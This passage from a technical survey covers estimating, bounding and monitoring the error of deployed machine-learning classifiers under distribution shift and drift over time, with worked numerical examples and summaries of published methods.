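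The term $\lambda$ matters again when no single classifier is right both in the test and in use. Suppose the laboratory changes its method and the correct cut-off in use becomes 6, while the distribution of results stays the same. If 10% of results lie between 5 and 6, a classifier with a cut-off of 5 is wrong on 10% of cases in use. The algorithm must still accept, because completeness requires this when the inputs haven't changed. The best joint error is also 10%, since any cut-off between 5 and 6 gets each of those cases wrong either in the test or in use. Klivans and colleagues therefore guarantee only an error of the order of $\lambda + \varepsilon$, and they prove that no algorithm of this kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

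Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the method to neural networks that predict a number, such as a price. The networks can have any fixed number of layers, but each unit's output may change only gradually with its input. Extreme inputs must be rare under P. The labels in deployment must also be bounded in some way, which the researchers show is necessary.

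For networks with one hidden layer of a standard type and bounded inputs, the running time is manageable. For the broadest class, it grows roughly as

$$2^{\,k\sqrt{k}\,2^{t-1}/\varepsilon},$$

where $k$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer and $t$ the number of layers. With 100 units, three layers and a tolerance of 0.1, the exponent is 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Networks in use often have dozens of layers with thousands of units each. The algorithm also trains its own predictor, so it can't certify a network that a company has already built.

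### Abstaining on individual inputs

In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed an algorithm that abstains on individual inputs, so that a few strange ones don't force the user to reject the whole dataset. It looks for models that agree with the chosen classifier on the training data but disagree with it on many inputs from Q, and abstains where they disagree. In the blood-test example, it would abstain on values from 4.9 to 5.1 and classify the rest.

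The method, which Klivans and colleagues call PQ learning, guarantees that the classifier answers few inputs from Q wrongly and would abstain on few inputs from P. The first guarantee holds for any inputs, including ones an attacker has chosen. But nothing limits how often the classifier abstains in use. It would never answer if every patient at a clinic had a result between 4.9 and 5.1.

An algorithm of this kind can also certify a whole dataset. It counts how many of the unlabelled inputs it abstains on and rejects the dataset if there are too many. If it accepts the dataset, wrong answers on all the abstained cases would add at most the fraction of inputs it abstained on to the error rate.

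Both uses require one rule in the class to give the correct labels under both P and Q. If the cut-off for a label changes between P and Q, the guarantee can fail without any extra abstentions. Computing the abstentions is also hard. Klivans and colleagues note that it is equivalent to a form of learning that researchers believe takes more than polynomial time, even for very simple rules.

### Estimating error from confidence

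Developers of large networks usually have to settle for an estimate of accuracy without a guarantee. The simplest estimate is the average of the confidence scores that most classifiers give with their answers. Networks' scores tend to be too high on unfamiliar inputs, so this average often overestimates accuracy.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which replaces the average with a count:

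1. On labelled test data, find the score that makes the share of cases below it equal to the test error.
2. On unlabelled data from Q, use the share of cases below the same score as the estimated error.

Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 10,000 test images wrong, and exactly 200 of its answers on those images have confidence scores below 0.62. If 700 of 10,000 deployment images have scores below 0.62, the estimated error rate in deployment is 7%.

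The estimate is correct if the number of right answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it. In the example, it would be correct if 300 of the 700 low-scoring answers were right and 300 high-scoring answers were wrong. If 900 high-scoring answers were wrong instead, the true error would be 13%.

Another method trains two networks on the same data from different random starts and uses their rate of disagreement on unlabelled inputs as the estimated error. This fails when both networks make the same mistakes.

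The table shows how many percentage points these estimates were from the true accuracy, on average, in experiments by Garg and colleagues.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| New versions of CIFAR-10 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Reviews by other Amazon customers | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
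| Handwritten digits from other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but it was off by 11 to 18 points in the last two. In those rows, the networks were trained on some types within each broad category and then used on other types. A network trained to recognise bears from images of brown bears may give a wrong answer with high confidence when shown a panda.

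Garg and colleagues proved that ATC is exact in a simple setting where a misleading feature, such as the background of a photograph, changes in reliability. In the same setting, it overestimates accuracy if the range of the useful feature shrinks.

### A bound from disagreement

Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg (2023) used disagreement to derive an upper bound on a classifier's error in use. They train a second network, the critic, to agree with the classifier on inputs from P and disagree with it on inputs from Q. Suppose the classifier has a test error of 2%, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of test images and 9% of images in use. The difference is 8 points, so the bound is 2% + 8%, or 10%, plus a margin for sampling error.

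The correct labels can be treated as the predictions of another critic, whose rate of disagreement with the classifier is the classifier's error rate. The increase in that rate from test data to deployment data is therefore the rise in error. The bound holds if this rise is no larger than the difference between the trained critic's two disagreement rates. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound is usually much tighter than Ben-David and colleagues' because it considers disagreement with one particular classifier instead of between every pair of models. It replaces $\lambda$ with the condition on the critic, but checking that condition also requires labels from Q.

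If the correct cut-off for a blood test changes but the distribution of results does not, no critic can disagree more often on Q than on P, so the bound stays at about 2% however many answers have become wrong. ATC and the disagreement between two networks fail in the same way because they also depend only on the inputs.

### Ranking models without labels

A hospital choosing between several models may only need to know which is most accurate on its own patients. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimators on this task, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets with different kinds of shift. It measured rank correlation, which is 1 if an estimator puts the models in the correct order and −1 if it reverses the order. An estimator can score 1 even if all its accuracy estimates are 20 points too high.

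The four estimators that did best were ATC, agreement between many models, neighbourhood invariance and COTT. When the accuracies of a set of models on two datasets follow a line like the one in *Accuracy on the Line*, the models' rates of agreement with each other often follow the same line, so developers can fit it without labels from Q. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's answer stays the same after a slight change to the image. COTT compares a model's predictions in deployment with the frequencies of the correct labels in data from P.

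The rank correlation was above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets for agreement, 19 for ATC and 18 for COTT. For neighbourhood invariance, it was above 0.7 on 15 of the 27 image datasets. Nine of the ten estimators had correlations above 0.7 on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on a set of photographs with new backgrounds, where the correct labels for given inputs probably changed little. Only four did on corrupted ImageNet images.

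The estimators did much worse on three datasets consisting of a group for which a misleading pattern from training fails.

| Dataset | Group tested | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds photographed on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| CelebA | Men with blond hair | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert | Women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

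Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. Label shift is probably a further problem for COTT, even when a model is accurate. Everyone in the CelebA group is blond, so if a model labels them all correctly, its predictions will be far from the label frequencies in P, and COTT will give it a low accuracy estimate.

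On slides from a new hospital in the WILDS tumour task, the correlation was −0.64 for agreement and 0.30 for ATC. If that hospital chose a model by agreement, it would tend to pick a worse one. ODP-Bench leaves out methods that require training additional models, so it doesn't test bounds like Rosenfeld and Garg's.

### A test for acceptable accuracy

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, ask a yes-or-no question instead. Is a model's accuracy on a user's unlabelled data at most a chosen margin below its test accuracy? Their filter has three steps:

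1. On separate labelled data from P, fit a small model that predicts whether the classifier's answer is correct from 12 signals, such as its confidence and the lead of its top answer over the next.
2. Average these predictions over the test data and over the user's data, which gives two estimated accuracies.
3. Call the classifier suitable if a statistical test shows that the second is not below the first by more than the margin. Otherwise, call the result inconclusive.

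Developers can keep the risk of wrongly approving a classifier at or below a chosen level, such as 5%, if they know how far each estimated accuracy is from the true one and correct the margin accordingly. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the estimated accuracy is 85% on the test data and 82% on the user's data. The estimated drop of 3 points is within the margin, so the filter would approve the classifier given enough data. But if the estimates are 5 points too high on the test data and 10 points too high on the user's data, true accuracy has fallen by 8 points, from 80% to 72%. The corrected margin is $5 + 5 - 10 = 0$ points, so the filter would not approve the classifier.

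Pouget and colleagues state that the filter has no guarantee without knowledge of these errors. They ran their experiments without the correction because the error on the user's data is hard to obtain. Even so, in nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, with a margin of zero, the filter never approved a dataset on which accuracy was more than 3 points below the test accuracy. Those experiments cover only changes of place and time in one kind of image. Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift and do not claim that it detects label shift. The filter also relies on users to supply representative data, and using it repeatedly for monitoring would require further statistical corrections.

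To find the correction, they recommend that developers occasionally label a small sample of the user's data. Estimating the correction to within 5 percentage points could take up to about 385 labelled cases, and with that many, developers could measure the classifier's accuracy directly about as precisely.

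## Deterioration over time

A hospital that labels a sample of its own cases learns how often a model is wrong at that time. The model's error can change later, even if the model stays the same, because patients, equipment and treatments change. This change in error is the term $R_t - R_0$ in the sum from the first section.

Some changes are gradual. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the phrase "neural network attack", which was once typical of papers on computer security and slowly became more common in papers on machine learning. Other changes are sudden, as when a laboratory replaces its equipment, or recurring, like the seasons. Using a model can also change the data. If a school gives extra help to students predicted to drop out, more of them will graduate, contrary to the predictions.

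The type of change determines which old data are still useful. After a sudden change, only data collected since then describe the present. With seasonal change, last winter's data may be a better guide to this winter than last month's. Data from before a model's release can't show the effects of its use.

### How much models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how the performance of four standard types of model (linear, random forest, gradient boosting and neural network) changed over time on 32 datasets. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the weather in Basel. In each of thousands of simulated deployments, the researchers trained a model on the year before a randomly chosen release date and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time.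 They divided the model's squared error at that later time by its squared error at release.

Vela and colleagues found that performance deteriorated in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. They don't say how large a rise in error counted as deterioration, so the figure doesn't show how much worse the models got. It is also a poor estimate for machine learning in general, since 26 of the 32 datasets concern airports or stocks.

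The errors of one model of patient waiting times and one weather model hardly changed for several years, even though waiting times drifted downward and the weather varied with the seasons. On another dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a linear model stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors grew, which would not have been visible in an average.

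A fixed model's expected error changes only if the process that produces inputs and outcomes changes. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data and that its causes lie in the models. Their results do show that the same change in the data can ruin one model and leave another almost unaffected, and that the change may be hard to see in a plot of the outcomes.

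They also found yearly cycles in the errors of some airport and hospital models, although the outcomes showed no obvious seasons. A model with such a cycle could seem reliable if someone retested it exactly a year after release, and still do badly every summer. Training a weather model on three months of data instead of a full year made the cycle stronger and its error peaks higher.

Yao and colleagues trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The table shows their results for ordinary training. Scores are the percentage of correct predictions, except for deaths in hospital, where they are the AUC multiplied by 100.

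| Task | Years covered | Held-out data from the training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying gender in school yearbook photos | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Predicting readmission to hospital | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Predicting death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Classifying news headlines | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
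| Classifying research papers by title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The abstract of *Wild-Time* gives an average performance drop of 20%, but the drops in the paper's table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. Neither figure is typical of deployed models, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with large, gradual drops. None of the 13 training methods they compared consistently outperformed ordinary training.

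Error doesn't always rise steadily as a model ages. The yearbook models, trained on photos from before 1970, did better on photos from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

Language models perform worse over time because people write about new things and old facts stop being true. The correct answer to the same question, such as "Who is the mayor of London?", can change, which is a case of concept shift. Yao and colleagues cite work by Angeliki Lazaridou and others, who found that language models were worse at predicting text written after their training period, and that the problem grew with time.

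A more recent test shows how badly ageing equipment can affect a model. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, used measurements that 16 chemical sensors made over three years. A neural network learned to distinguish five gases using the first two of ten batches. On the last five batches, its accuracy averaged 58% across the gases, well above the 20% expected from guessing, but its confidence had become misleading. Its average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 2.15, rising to 3.0 in the final batch. Assigning each gas a probability of 20% would have given a loss of 1.61.

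### A bound from the rate of change

The simplest bound on future error adds up the changes in each period. Let $Q_s$ be the deployment distribution in month $s$. From one month to the next, a classifier's error can rise by at most the total variation between the two distributions, so

$$R_t \le R_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mathrm{TV}(Q_{s-1}, Q_s).$$

If the error at release is 2% and the data distribution changes by at most 0.005 in total variation each month, the error after a year is at most 2% + 12 × 0.5%, or 8%. If we instead start from 3.2%, the upper bound on the release error from a test on 10,000 images, the limit is 9.2%.

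The formula can also be used to schedule tests. If the true error at release is 2% and users need it to stay below 5%, the guarantee lasts six months, after which someone has to measure the error again.

The sum can be much larger than the net change. Suppose a street camera's images get darker each month until December and then lighter again until June. Over the year, the monthly changes could add up to 6 points, even though the images and the classifier's error end up where they began. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, note that the direct distance between the first and last distributions is never more than the sum. They also measure the distance between distributions only by how much the difference can change the results of the models under consideration, which gives a smaller number than total variation.

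The main weakness of the bound is that it depends on the future rate of change, which nobody can measure in advance. Even if no monthly change exceeded 0.005 for three years, next month's change could be 0.5. An engineer may have good reasons to expect slow change, such as a sensor coating that wears away at a known speed, but the bound is only as reliable as those reasons.

### How much past data to use

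Developers who want to know a model's current error, or to retrain it, must decide how far back their data should go. A short window contains few cases, so chance has a large effect. A long one includes cases that no longer represent the present. If the distribution moves by at most $\Delta$ with each new example, then, ignoring constants, using the latest $r$ examples gives an error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} + r\Delta.$$

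The first term is noise and the second is staleness. Their total is smallest when the window is $r = (2\Delta)^{-2/3}$ examples long. For $\Delta = 0.0001$, the best window is about 290 examples. Noise contributes 0.06 and staleness 0.03, for a total of about 0.09. Including older data would not reduce this total. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times as long and the total would halve.

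The constants depend on the task. For a classifier that is wrong about 2% of the time, the standard deviation of right-or-wrong scores is 0.14, much lower than the formula assumes. The average example in the window is also half as old as the oldest. With both corrections, the best window is about 125 examples and the total is about 1.9 percentage points.

Retraining needs a longer window than measuring one model's error, because developers have to compare many models. The noise term becomes $\sqrt{\nu/r}$, where $\nu$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. For linear classifiers with 99 features, $\nu$ is 100. At the same rate of drift, the best window is then about 1,360 examples, and the noise and drift terms add up to 0.41, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

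### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

These calculations require $\Delta$, which developers rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose a window without it:

1. Start with the latest example.
2. Compare the average results on the latest $r$ examples with those on the latest $2r$, for every model in the class, and find the largest difference.
3. If chance could explain this difference, double the window and repeat.
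4. Otherwise, stop and use the latest $r$.

This works because a drift too small to stand out from the noise does little harm, while a difference too large for chance shows that the older examples come from a different distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the error bound is within a constant factor of the best one possible for someone who knew the drift. But the factor is large. With the constants in their proof, the margin would be more than 90 percentage points at a risk of 5%, even for a single model and 8,192 examples without drift.

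Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, consider data that arrive in batches, such as one per month. For each possible window of recent batches, they calculate the average error and a margin for noise. They then check whether that average differs from the average of any shorter window by more than the two margins combined. Any excess suggests that the longer window includes outdated data. They choose the window with the smallest sum of noise margin and excess.

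Suppose a model's measured error is 6% over the last month, 5% over the last three months and 2.5% over the last year, with margins of 2, 1.2 and 0.6 percentage points. The monthly figure's total is its margin, 2 points. The three-month figure agrees with the monthly one within their combined margins, so its total is also just its margin, 1.2 points. The yearly figure is 3.5 points below the monthly one, which exceeds their combined margins by 0.9 points. Adding that excess to the yearly figure's own margin of 0.6 gives a total of 1.5 points. The method chooses the three-month period because it has the lowest total, and estimates the current error at 5%.

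If the last change was sudden, the method does about as well as if it had used only the data collected after that change. The guarantee again holds only up to constants and a logarithmic factor. It also covers only the current error, so forecasting future error would still require an assumption about future drift.

Han, Huang and Wang used the same approach to choose between models. One task was to estimate each week what share of new machine-learning papers concerned deep learning. The adaptive method's average excess error was 0.0024, compared with 0.0017 for the best fixed window, 64 weeks, and 0.0067 for a one-week window. Another task was to predict the prices of flats in Dubai, where the market changed more abruptly. The best fixed window there was four months, with an error of 0.069, compared with 0.071 for the adaptive method and 0.095 for a window covering all 16 years. The adaptive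 method came close to the best fixed window on both tasks, though it didn't beat it on either, and nobody had to choose the window length in advance. In these experiments the researchers dropped part of the noise margin that their proof requires.

Both methods use an unbroken stretch of recent data, so they can't skip the summer and use last winter's cases, even when those would be the best guide to this winter.

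### Model sensitivity and the speed of drift

The summed bound ignores the model, although the same drift can affect two models very differently. Landers proposes a bound that includes the model's sensitivity. Let $r(t)$ be a model's average loss at time $t$ during a deployment of length $T$. The argument has three steps:

1. The loss can vary over time only if its slope is sometimes different from zero. By a standard inequality, its variance over the deployment is at most $\frac{T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T r'(t)^2\,dt$.
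2. As the inputs $X_t$ drift with velocity $\dot{X}_t$, the model's score changes at a rate $J\dot{X}_t$, where $J$ (the Jacobian) contains the score's sensitivity to each input feature.
3. If the loss changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the score, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \le \frac{\beta^2 T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T E\|J\dot{X}_t\|^2\,dt.$$

If drift changes the score by 0.1 a year at a constant rate and $\beta = 1$, the standard deviation of the loss over one year is at most $0.1/\pi$, or about 0.032. The bound would be zero for a model that does not use the drifting features, however fast they changed.

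This limits how much the loss varies, but not how high it is. If a model is always equally bad, its loss has no variance. In the gas experiment, making the network less sensitive in every direction cut the variance of its loss between batches from 0.65 to 0.02, but also lowered its accuracy from 58% to 50%.

The bound assumes that the inputs move smoothly and that the relation between inputs and labels doesn't change. The loss must also vary smoothly with the input, which excludes the 0–1 error. The third step makes the most restrictive assumption, which can fail even under pure covariate shift because inputs can drift to a region where the labels are different, so the loss rises while the model's score stays the same. Landers simulated this in 400 runs, and the bound failed in every one. A version with an extra term for the change in labels held in all of them, but calculating that term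 requires knowing how the labels depend on the inputs.

A more practical result is a training method that reduces the model's sensitivity only in the directions in which inputs have drifted before. On the gas data, this raised accuracy from 58% to 68%, while using random directions made no difference. The method relies on inputs continuing to drift in the same directions. On a dataset of urban air quality, using directions estimated before deployment lowered the squared error only from 0.449 to 0.445.

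### The chance of a new regime

Some environments switch between a few distinct states, such as calm and crisis in financial markets. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, describes this case with two states. Let $a$ be the share of crisis cases in the training data and $p$ their share in the next period. If the model's error within each state stays the same, its overall error changes by

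$$(p-a)(R_{\text{crisis}} - R_{\text{calm}}).$$

Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of cases in calm periods and 30% in a crisis, and 5% of the training cases come from a crisis. Its overall error on data with that mix is 3.4%. If a quarter of future cases come from a crisis, its error rises by 5.6 points (0.20 × 28), to 9%. The error does not change if the share of crisis cases stays the same or if the model does equally well in both states.

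To use this as a forecast, developers have to know the probabilities of switching between states and assume that they are constant, that there are only two states, and that each state always produces the same kind of data. Poudel proved that when the training data contain no crisis, some extra error, proportional to the chance of a crisis, is unavoidable in the worst case. This is because two kinds of crisis with opposite correct answers could follow the same calm period, and no amount of calm data would show which one to prepare for.

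Poudel tested the idea on 25 years of prices for ten stock indices, training five models on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then testing them on the following two years. A penalty calculated from the actual share of crisis days in those two years had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change in error. When the penalty was calculated only from the training data, the correlation was 0.08, which is consistent with no relationship.

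Even the 0.73 is weak evidence. The study calculated both the "training" error and the "future" error from the same error rates on calm and crisis days in the later period, changing only the proportion of each. The penalty and the outcome therefore share the factor $p-a$, which builds in some correlation. The 0.08 matters more to someone about to release a model, since eight years of prices were not enough to forecast how often crises would occur.

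### When predictions change the outcome

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced a framework called performative prediction for models that influence the data they are later tested on. Let $\theta$ stand for a model and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results from using it. Developers who keep retraining on the latest data follow the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\ E_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

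A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

When a navigation app predicts a longer travel time for a road, some drivers go elsewhere and the road gets faster. Suppose the actual time in minutes is 60 minus half the prediction. If the app first predicts 60 minutes, the road takes 30. After retraining, it predicts 30 and the road takes 45. The next predictions are 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and they eventually settle at 40, where the prediction is correct. If drivers respond more strongly, so that the time is 100 minus 1.5 times the prediction, a prediction of 40 would still be correct, but retraining moves any other prediction further away from it. For example, a prediction of 42 leads to 37, then 44.5, then 33.25.

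Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the general condition from the earlier work. Retraining settles if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can move, in Wasserstein distance, for each unit of change in the model, $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature. For squared error in the road example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition is that the travel time must change by less than the prediction does. Neural networks usually lack the required curvature, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can still settle under a different assumption about how the data respond.

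Sometimes there is no stable model. In an example adapted from Farina and Perdomo, a school helps students when a model gives them at most a 50% chance of graduating. All the students are alike, and they graduate if and only if they get help. If the model predicts 0%, the school helps everyone, and everyone graduates. The retrained model then predicts 100%, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates. The next model predicts 0% again, and the cycle continues forever. Every new model has a test error of 0% on last year's students and a deployment error of 100% on this year's. Real responses are less extreme, but Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin that the chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off for help.

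Retraining on all past years instead of only the latest one makes the predictions settle. In the example, they go 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, and keep approaching 50%. Farina and Perdomo proved a general version. If a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then choosing at random among the models it has produced is approximately stable, however the models affect the data. This means that no single model would have had a noticeably lower loss on the data that resulted from using those models.

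Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the school example, predictions close to 50% are about right on average, but the school still helps everyone in one year and nobody in the next. A constant prediction of exactly 50% would lead it to help every student every year. Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always possible, however people respond to them, but are often undesirable.

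Institutions and other algorithms can also respond to a deployed system. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give the examples of job applicants who rewrite their CVs for screening software, regulators who change the rules for automated trading, and pricing programs that adapt to each other. They argue that the more aggressively a system exploits past patterns, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the sooner the system's advantage disappears. Their argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how quickly performance falls.

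They also describe a possible future in radiology in which doctors come to rely on a model, catch fewer of its mistakes, and confirm its suggestions, and the confirmed suggestions then become training data. A hospital that treated those confirmations as correct labels could record a falling error rate while the model missed as many tumours as before.

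## Monitoring a deployed model

A hospital can keep measuring a model's error, instead of forecasting it, by regularly labelling random samples of recent cases. This works for every kind of shift because the samples come from Q. But last month's labels can't show how well the model will perform on images from a new scanner that arrives tomorrow.

### The cost of noticing a rise

Suppose a classifier had an error of 2% at release ($p_0$) and the hospital wants to know if it has risen to 4% ($p_1$). The hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. The number of random labels it needs is about

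$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 \approx 390,$$

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The alarm goes off at 13 mistakes, compared with about 8 expected at an error of 2%. Smaller rises cost much more to detect. A rise to 3% would take about 1,400 labels.

If the model handles 1,000 cases a week and specialists label 20 of them, collecting 390 labels takes about 20 weeks. In that time, an error rate of 4% instead of 2% would mean about 400 extra mistakes.

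### Repeated checks

The 5% risk applies to a single test planned in advance. If the model's error stays at 2%, a hospital that runs a new test on fresh cases every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year ($1-0.95^{12}$). Retesting all the cases collected so far each month makes the risk grow more slowly, but a false alarm is still certain eventually if the testing never stops.

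Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated checks on up to 1,000 random yes-or-no results. An ordinary test set to a 10% false-alarm risk soon exceeded that level. Splitting the 10% among the checks fixes this but makes the test slower to detect real changes.

Their solution uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. The idea behind one type of confidence sequence is a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets that the classifier's error is above 2%. After each labelled case, the gambler's money doubles if the classifier was wrong and is multiplied by 0.96/0.98 if it was right. If the error is 2%, the average multiplier is

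$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.96}{0.98} = 1,$$

so the game is fair. The chance of ever turning \$1 into \$20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20, however long it lasts (Ville's inequality). The hospital can therefore check after every case and raise an alarm at \$20, with at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false one. If the error is 4% from the start, the alarm takes roughly 400 labels on average, though some runs take twice as long.

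This game treats the 2% as exact. Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure also allows for uncertainty about the error at release:

1. Use the test data to calculate an upper bound on the error at release.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower bound on the average error since release, using a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

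The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the probabilities allowed for each of the two bounds to be wrong. The cases must be independent, but their distribution can change in any way, and the labels can arrive late or in batches.

A long good record can delay the alarm, because the procedure tracks the average error since release. If the error is 2% for the first 1,000 cases and 6% afterwards, the average passes 4% only after another 1,000 cases. One remedy is to start a new test after every case and raise an alarm when any test does, but this gives a weaker guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm risk of $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ cases. To raise this minimum to 10,000 cases, the gambler in each test would have to turn \$1 into \$10,000, which takes about 1,200 labels at an error of 4%.

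Dependence between cases is a further problem for systems that act over time, because many standard sequential tests assume independence. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) found that the rewards of a simulated running robot were correlated over hundreds of time steps. They instead treated whole runs as independent and weighted each step using the correlations within runs. Their method detected deterioration faster than the standard tests, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

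### Combining human and model-made labels

Another model can judge the classifier's answers cheaply, but the judge makes mistakes too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a few human labels to correct for them. Let $y_i$ be 1 if a human finds answer $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $f_i$ be the judge's verdict on the same scale. With $n$ human-labelled cases and $N$ others, the estimated error is

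$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y_i).$$

Suppose the judge marks 6% of 10,000 answers as wrong. On another 400 answers, it marks 5% as wrong, while specialists find only 3% wrong. The judge's rate on those 400 is 2 points too high, so the estimated error rate for the 10,000 is 6% − 2% = 4%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. Labelling only the answers that patients complained about would break this condition.

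A good judge reduces the number of human labels required. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with plenty of unlabelled cases, the fractional reduction is roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. When mistakes are rare, this reduction can be smaller than the judge's accuracy suggests. Take a judge that catches 80% of the classifier's mistakes and wrongly flags 2% of its correct answers. The judge is right about 97% of the time, but when the classifier's error rate is 2%, more than half of the judge's flags are false. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, detecting the rise from 2% to 4% still takes about 230 human labels instead of 390.

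At an error of 2%, the formula above would be less precise with this judge than the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues therefore use a later version that multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight. The best weight here is about 0.45, and a useless judge would get a weight of zero.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined this method with a confidence sequence. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to the images a classifier received, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. In another experiment, with a language model answering questions, the average error passed the limit at step 280, and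 the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. These delays are long given that the researchers allowed a 25% risk of a false alarm.

### Alarms without labels

Many monitoring tools compare incoming data with older data and raise an alarm if they differ. These alarms can mislead because many changes in the inputs are harmless. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) studied a model that detects tumours in tissue images. They compared images from three hospitals that shared a type of scanner with images from two hospitals that used other types. On two common measures, the shift at both hospitals with other scanners was about 25 times the normal variation between samples.

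The model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one outside hospital but rose slightly at the other. A third measure of shift was twice as large at the hospital where the model did well as at the one where it did badly. The model's average confidence was a better guide to its AUC, falling at the first hospital and rising at the second. But this evidence comes from only two sites, since the 20 batches that Guan and Zhou tested from each hospital were all samples of that hospital's images.

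Like the label-free estimates of error, confidence alarms miss concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Sanderink (2026) proves in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* that no alarm based only on a fixed model's uncertainty scores can do better than chance in this case. In a test with 10,000 images, average uncertainty detected the effects of image corruption with an AUC of 0.955. When Sanderink changed the labels but not the images, the AUC was exactly 0.500.

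Sanderink's main application is a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks by expected return. Average uncertainty identified the model's bad days with an AUC of only about 0.55. Comparing the rankings with the part of each return known before the forecast period ended raised the AUC to 0.796. For sudden breaks in the model's performance, the comparison gave a warning a median of 25 trading days earlier than a measure based on completed returns. These results come from simulations on historical data.

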